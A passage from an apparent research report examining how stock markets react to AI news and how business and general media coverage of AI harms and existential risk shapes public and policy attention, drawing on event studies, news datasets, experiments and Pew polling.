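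Luria also doubted that a slowdown would happen, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. But investors may have been pricing in a small chance of a slowdown, as with the Citrini memo. Technology stocks fell two months before Anthropic's own offering, which would be a strange result if Amodei's warning was a way to sell shares.

Roytburg mentioned the cyberattack demonstrations in half a sentence, and Xinhua referred only to "emerging safety risks". The market coverage made Amodei's essay more widely known, but people who discovered it that way would have learned more about which stocks were likely to gain than about why he wanted to slow down.

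### Event studies of AI news

Two studies from 2026 try to measure how investors react to AI news, and both illustrate how hard it is to attribute a share-price fall to a single cause.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, priced far below its American rivals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 at prices closer to theirs.

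| Price change | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | No figure | −17.1% |

The indices moved almost identically in the two falls, so a news report could have described both in the same words. Taboga, an economist at the Banca d'Italia, interprets them very differently. R1 seemed to show that a good model needed far fewer chips, which was bad for Nvidia. K3 added another strong seller at the going price, which was worst for smaller laboratories that had nothing else to sell.

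He warns that these are raw price changes, not estimates of what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. This other news could have hidden part of the releases' effect or added to it, so the figures don't set an upper limit on that effect.

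If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, a 1.5% fall in the index implies a 3% fall in its shares. This rough adjustment leaves an abnormal return of about −14% for R1 and only −1.6% for K3. A headline blaming Nvidia's July fall on a Chinese model would have had very little evidence behind it.

Taboga also had to choose which days to study. R1 had been public for a week when prices fell, and he follows market commentators in placing the reaction between 24 and 27 January, after figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses had spread. That is reasonable, but it means he chose the days partly on the basis of the commentators' explanation, which those days now seem to support. As with the Citrini memo, prices moved after a delay, once enough people were talking about information that was available to anyone.

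A fall in a share price reflects what investors fear that day, and they can be wrong. The explanation commentators gave in January 2025 proved a poor forecast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) used an event study of 31 companies to examine how investors reacted in early 2026 when Anthropic showed that AI agents could modernise old code. Eight of the companies, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that depend on such systems, and seven are large software and cloud companies that serve as the benchmark.

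In the three trading days around 24 February, the service companies did 6.39% worse than the benchmark. About 5.5 points of that gap arose on Monday 23 February, the day of the Citrini sell-off, and without that day the gap is 0.92%. Gong attributes the fall to news about AI and old Cobol code, but newspapers attributed much of that day's damage to Citrini's memo about unemployment. American Express is in Gong's group of payment companies, so Gong treats its fall as a reaction to the Cobol news, while the press treated it as a reaction to Citrini. IBM's 13% fall alone accounts for about 1.6 points of the service companies' average.

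One result in the study counts against the Cobol explanation. Gong scored each company by how often its filings mention old systems and how to replace them, and shares in companies with higher scores did not clearly fall further. Shares in companies that sell services for those systems fell an extra 2.6 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test probably overstates the strength of this evidence, because shares in similar companies move together on a single day and so are not independent.

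The benchmark is also flawed because it includes software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, which investors were selling because of AI too. Subtracting their losses makes other companies' losses look smaller. Gong reasonably calls the exercise illustrative.

### What older research says about explanations

Finance researchers have long doubted newspapers' explanations for price moves. In 1989 the economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers listed the 50 largest daily moves in the S&P index since the Second World War, with the New York Times's explanation for each. They judged that in most cases the cited news was not especially important. When the index fell by nearly 7% on 3 September 1946, the Times reported that there was no basic reason for the fall.

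"What Moves Stock Prices?" also started with 49 major political and world events, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, and measured how far the market moved. The average move, up or down, was about 1.5%, compared with 0.6% on an ordinary day. News matters, but even very big news often moves the whole market by only a percentage point or two, so it would be surprising if a Substack post did as much.

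In a 2021 study, Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Marco Sammon had readers classify next-day newspaper accounts of more than 6,200 large moves in 16 national stock markets, going back to 1900 in the United States. When the accounts gave a clear reason for a move, the market was calmer afterwards. That suggests the explanations contain real information, since a guess made on deadline shouldn't predict how calm the market will be. Clear explanations have also become more common over the past century, perhaps because reporters know more than they used to or have become more willing to name a cause.

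Baker and colleagues counted only American market moves of at least 2.5%, and none of the S&P 500 falls in this section is close to that size. Their evidence that newspapers can explain a real crash therefore doesn't extend to a day like 14 September 2026, when the index lost half a percent and there may have been little to explain.

In a 2007 study, Paul Tetlock tested whether the coverage itself moves prices. He used software to measure the pessimism of the Wall Street Journal's daily column "Abreast of the Market" from 1984 to 1999. After an unusually gloomy column, the Dow tended to fall by about 0.08% more the next day, then recover most of that loss within a week. Low returns also tended to make the next column gloomier.

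The effect is very small, about 40 points (0.08%) at the Dow's September 2026 level. The Citrini memo could well have had a larger effect, since it was a frightening story with 19 million views rather than a routine column summarising the previous day. Researchers can still look for a similar reversal, because prices should recover within days if a scare moved them without telling investors anything new. On the Tuesday after the memo, Capital One's shares rose about 4%, recovering nearly half of Monday's 8% fall, while Visa, Mastercard and American Express barely moved, according to The Defiant. One day is too short to settle the question, and by early March software shares were still far below where they had started the year.

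Market reporters also look for a cause only after a fall. Suppose 20 alarming claims about AI go viral in a year, and the S&P 500 falls by 1% or more on one trading day in ten for unrelated reasons. About two of the claims would come just before such a fall by chance, and each might become the story of the day. Market coverage would not mention the other 18, so its readers would tend to think that viral warnings usually lower share prices.

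Reporters don't always link a fall in share prices to an AI warning published the same day. When Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that AI companies' own staff feared their strongest models, shares fell that day, but reporters blamed tariffs and inflation. To measure how much AI warnings move prices, a researcher would have to list warnings from a source other than market news, include those that no fall followed, and record the minute each became public. Prices in the following hour would then show whether investors sold before or after the headlines appeared.

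## What reaches the public and policymakers

Few people who don't own shares read analysts' notes, but many business reporters' stories about AI are free online. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best indication of how many. Its dataset consists of English-language news about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024.

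### Who publishes the stories about harm

The researchers searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news, for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". After they removed press-release sites and other domains not on a list of established news outlets, 178,172 web addresses remained. Their software could download only 31,252 of these articles (17.5%), because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or sign-up.

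GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then picked out the articles that described an effect of an AI system, summarised the harmful effects and sorted each one into one of the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Shen also used. Its classifications closely matched those of people who sorted 300 of the harms by hand. The final set contained 12,385 articles that reported harm, 7,983 of them from American outlets.

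| American outlet | Articles reporting AI harm | Share of the American articles |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 836 | 10.5% |
| Fortune | 593 | 7.4% |
| Business Insider | 523 | 6.6% |
| CNBC | 458 | 5.7% |
| Benzinga | 248 | 3.1% |
| Fox Business | 248 | 3.1% |
| Quartz | 236 | 3.0% |
| All seven business outlets | 3,142 | 39.4% |
| The Washington Post | 503 | 6.3% |
| The New York Times | 366 | 4.6% |

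Forbes alone supplied nearly as many articles as the Post and the Times combined. But not all seven outlets write mainly for investors. Benzinga is for traders, while Business Insider and Quartz aim for a much broader readership.

The 39% is a share of the articles the software could download, and a different list of sites would have given a different figure. The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and the Financial Times are not among the study's largest contributors, probably because of their paywalls. Adding them would raise the business share, but the software also missed articles from general newspapers with paywalls, so the true share could be higher or lower.

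The count also doesn't measure balance, since an outlet that publishes many articles about AI will publish many that mention a harm, even if most of its AI coverage is enthusiastic.

Shen's study of the Journal gave a weight of zero to three of the seven domains. Allaham and colleagues found that American articles did cover these domains, with 20% reporting discrimination or toxic content, 20% reporting unsafe or failing AI systems, and 9% reporting problems such as overreliance. The outlets differ, but these figures make it more likely that Shen's zeros came from the matching method than from a lack of coverage in the Journal.

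### Differences between countries and political camps

| Share of articles reporting each kind of harm | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
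| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Human–computer interaction | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

One article can report several kinds of harm, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Socioeconomic harm, which includes lost jobs and inequality, was the most reported kind in the United States and South Africa, and misuse was the most reported in the other four countries. The researchers suggest that national history partly explains these differences, such as South Africa's attention to social justice. But the Daily Maverick published 72% of the South African articles and the Jerusalem Post 71% of the Israeli ones, so the results for those two countries may mostly reflect one outlet each.

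*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a companion study of 27 countries by the same researchers, used different categories. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks.

The researchers took political ratings for the American outlets from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" reported misuse in 43% of their articles and discrimination in 36%, compared with 36% and 25% for outlets rated "left". Within these categories, the right-wing outlets worried that governments or companies would use AI to suppress conservative views, while the left-wing ones worried about far-right propaganda and about algorithms that had refused mortgages to people of colour or wrongly identified them as criminals.

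Outlets rated "right-center" had the highest share of articles on socioeconomic harm, at 40%, and those rated "right" had the lowest, at 26%. The gap is largely between business outlets and political blogs, rather than between moderate and firm conservatives. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied about 93% of the right-center articles, while the "right" group consists mostly of political commentary sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters.

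Some business outlets thus often write about jobs and inequality. But the category also covers weak regulation and competition between AI developers, so an article about which company is winning the AI race could count as a report of harm to society.

### How stories leave the business pages

News agencies sell the same text to many outlets, which can present it differently. In June 2025 an Associated Press (2025) story about Americans' trust in the news ran on the website of The Washington Times, a general newspaper. MarketBeat, a site for people who trade shares, ran it too, under a bulleted summary that ended by promoting five stocks to own in July. Business magazines also buy agency stories on subjects that have little to do with business. Fortune, for example, carried the Associated Press report on teenagers' news habits, Bauder and Sanders's *57% of Americans between 13 and 17 years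 old get news from* (2026).

Neither story was about AI, but Fortune also ran the agency's report on Zuckerberg's long essay. Allaham and colleagues counted articles by website, so they would count an agency story on Fortune's site as Fortune's. Their 39% is the share of articles that business outlets published, and business reporters wrote somewhat less than that.

Free business sites also reach people through aggregators, which show their articles alongside other outlets'. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), a poll conducted in May 2026, found that 32% of Americans had got news from Google News in the past month, 17% from Yahoo News, 14% from Apple News and 11% from MSN. It also found that 10% had got news from ChatGPT, whose maker licenses journalism from several business publishers.

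Researchers also pass on business stories. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, describes the experts' debate about jobs. It links to The New York Times for the warnings and, for the opposite view, to a Fortune article in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo argued that AI was creating jobs.

A market fall gives general outlets a reason to cover something they would otherwise ignore. The Citrini memo spread this way, from an investment newsletter to general magazines and then to a White House economist, who dismissed it. His reply shows that officials had heard of the memo, but not that it affected policy.

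Policymakers also receive news coverage indirectly, through the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which record cases of harm and rely heavily on press reports. To build their list of search terms, Allaham and colleagues took 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from the AI Incident Database, or about five per incident. A regulator who consults such a database sees the harms that reporters chose to cover. If business outlets supply much of the free coverage and skip harms that cost no company money, the database will tend to include few of those harms. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the sources in these databases are business outlets.

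What reaches people through newsletters and podcasts is the hardest to measure. According to Republic World's *Teens Embrace Social Media and Influencers for News but Remain Skeptical*, 43% of American adults at least sometimes get information on national issues from influencers or independent creators. That figure doesn't separate investors who publish newsletters or podcasts from other creators.

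### Few regular readers, but wide trust

Forbes contributed the most articles to Allaham and colleagues' count, but only 10% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans regularly got news from it, according to *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew survey of 9,482 adults. The Journal reached 16% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans. By comparison, 57% of Republicans regularly got news from Fox News and 48% of Democrats from CNN. The Media Insight Project (2026) found that 36% of adults and 17% of teenagers regularly follow news about business and the economy.

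The people who do read business outlets come from both parties, which is unusual. The Associated Press reported that Forbes and the Journal were the only two of the 30 news sources in Pew's survey that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to trust than distrust. A year later, YouGov asked about 48 outlets and found ten with positive net trust in both parties. Five of them were Forbes, the Journal, the Financial Times, Business Insider and The Economist.

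A warning about AI in one of these outlets may therefore face less suspicion than the same warning on CNN or Fox News. This is only an inference, because people rated the outlets' news in general and were not asked about AI.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

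The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that every group read the same style of writing. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about present harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

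The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which people thought much more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if none were true. The drop disappeared when they repeated the test with more people.

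The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. But participants could rate every harm highly without having to choose among them. Editors have limited front-page space and regulators have fixed budgets, so either could still neglect present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

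The headlines also had no investor angle. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the news, so their results don't show how people respond when the same danger is presented as a threat to a share price.

### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would persuade people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 Americans. Each participant picked the most and least compelling message in each of 15 rounds.

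Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking with older psychological research suggesting that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond to what affects their own lives, but they didn't test these explanations. They also used only three messages per theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health.

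This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can make someone think a catastrophe is more likely without making them want to do anything about it.

Job loss is also the harm that business outlets report most readily, since companies announce layoffs to investors. This may not give business coverage unusual political force, because in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

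The researchers also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter calling for a pause, a 2023 statement by leading scientists and executives, and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT, and the lawsuit that followed. This is some of the clearest evidence that particular news stories raised public interest in AI regulation, though searches measure curiosity rather than opinion. The story spread without a stock market reaction to OpenAI, which had no listed shares.

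In the organisation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that public opinion constrains politicians less on such low-ranking issues, leaving policy largely to elites and institutions. If that holds for AI, what legislators and their staff read may matter more than what the public reads. Nobody appears to have surveyed legislators and their staff about where they get their AI news.

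### Rising coverage, uneven worry

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park give the share who say it does:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

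Public concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has barely moved since. Coverage kept growing, and by Shen's count, AI risk took up a larger share of the Journal's articles in 2025 than in any earlier year. If the amount of coverage drove public concern, concern should have kept rising too, unless most people open to worrying were already worried.

Although the total is flat, concern has risen by 13 points since 2023 among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same news events, so they either saw different coverage or were also responding to something else.

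Expectations about jobs have changed more steadily. In June 2026, 71% of adults thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among those under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The Citrini memo and the monthly layoff reports appeared in that period, but the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs also widened, so some of the worry may come from people's own trouble finding work rather than from press coverage.

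### What else could explain public opinion

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, yet more people expected AI to harm society than to help it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that people who are familiar with AI tend to trust it more. This may be because using AI reassures them, or because people who already like AI use it more. The rise in concern among under-30s suggests that use doesn't always reassure people.

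People's political party affects both which outlets they read and what they think about technology companies, so an outlet's readers may share an opinion that it did nothing to create. Party may matter less for views on regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's support for legal rules depended largely on whether they thought existing regulation was adequate, though politics played a bigger part among those who saw AI mainly as a risk.

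The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that, across 48 countries and territories, social media and video networks have overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way to get news. In the United States, 60% of people told YouGov that they had got news from social media in the past month. But posts often link to or repeat news stories, so social media spreads business coverage as well as competing with it. These surveys ask about news in general, and people may get AI news from different sources.

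### From a common frame to a changed mind

Researchers who study news often assume that coverage shapes public opinion without testing whether it does. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, writes that readers' opinions often mirror the way the media frame a technology, and cites earlier studies in support. Her own work examines 240 British articles about generative AI and 248 about big data, but does not study readers. Allaham and colleagues likewise cite older research for the influence of news on opinion, then measure only the news. Both studies can show which ideas were available to readers, but not whether readers adopted them.

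Any effect of the Journal's coverage on public opinion might be hard to see in national polls. About 14% of American adults regularly get news from the Journal. Suppose its coverage changed their views by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as much as the existential headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, and that the change lasted. The national average would shift by only about 0.04 points (0.28 × 0.14). The effect could be larger if other outlets and social media repeated the Journal's stories, or close to zero if readers forgot them within a week.

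No published study appears to compare the AI opinions of people who read business news with those of people who don't. Pew could make a similar comparison without a new survey. It asked members of the same standing panel about their news sources and about AI, so it could match the answers of people who took both surveys. If everyone in the 2026 AI survey had also taken the earlier news survey, about 490 of them would be regular Journal readers, enough to detect a gap of about seven percentage points in how many are worried. Such a gap would not show that reading the Journal caused the difference, since its readers are likely to be richer and more likely to own shares.

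Only an experiment could settle the question of cause. Researchers could write two stories from the same facts about a fictional delay to a dangerous model's release, one leading with the fall in the developer's shares and the other with the attack the delay prevents, and give each to a different group. Participants would say how dangerous they thought the model was and whether the delay was a good idea, then answer again a month later. Researchers could also test legislative staff, who would be harder to recruit but whose opinions affect policy more directly.
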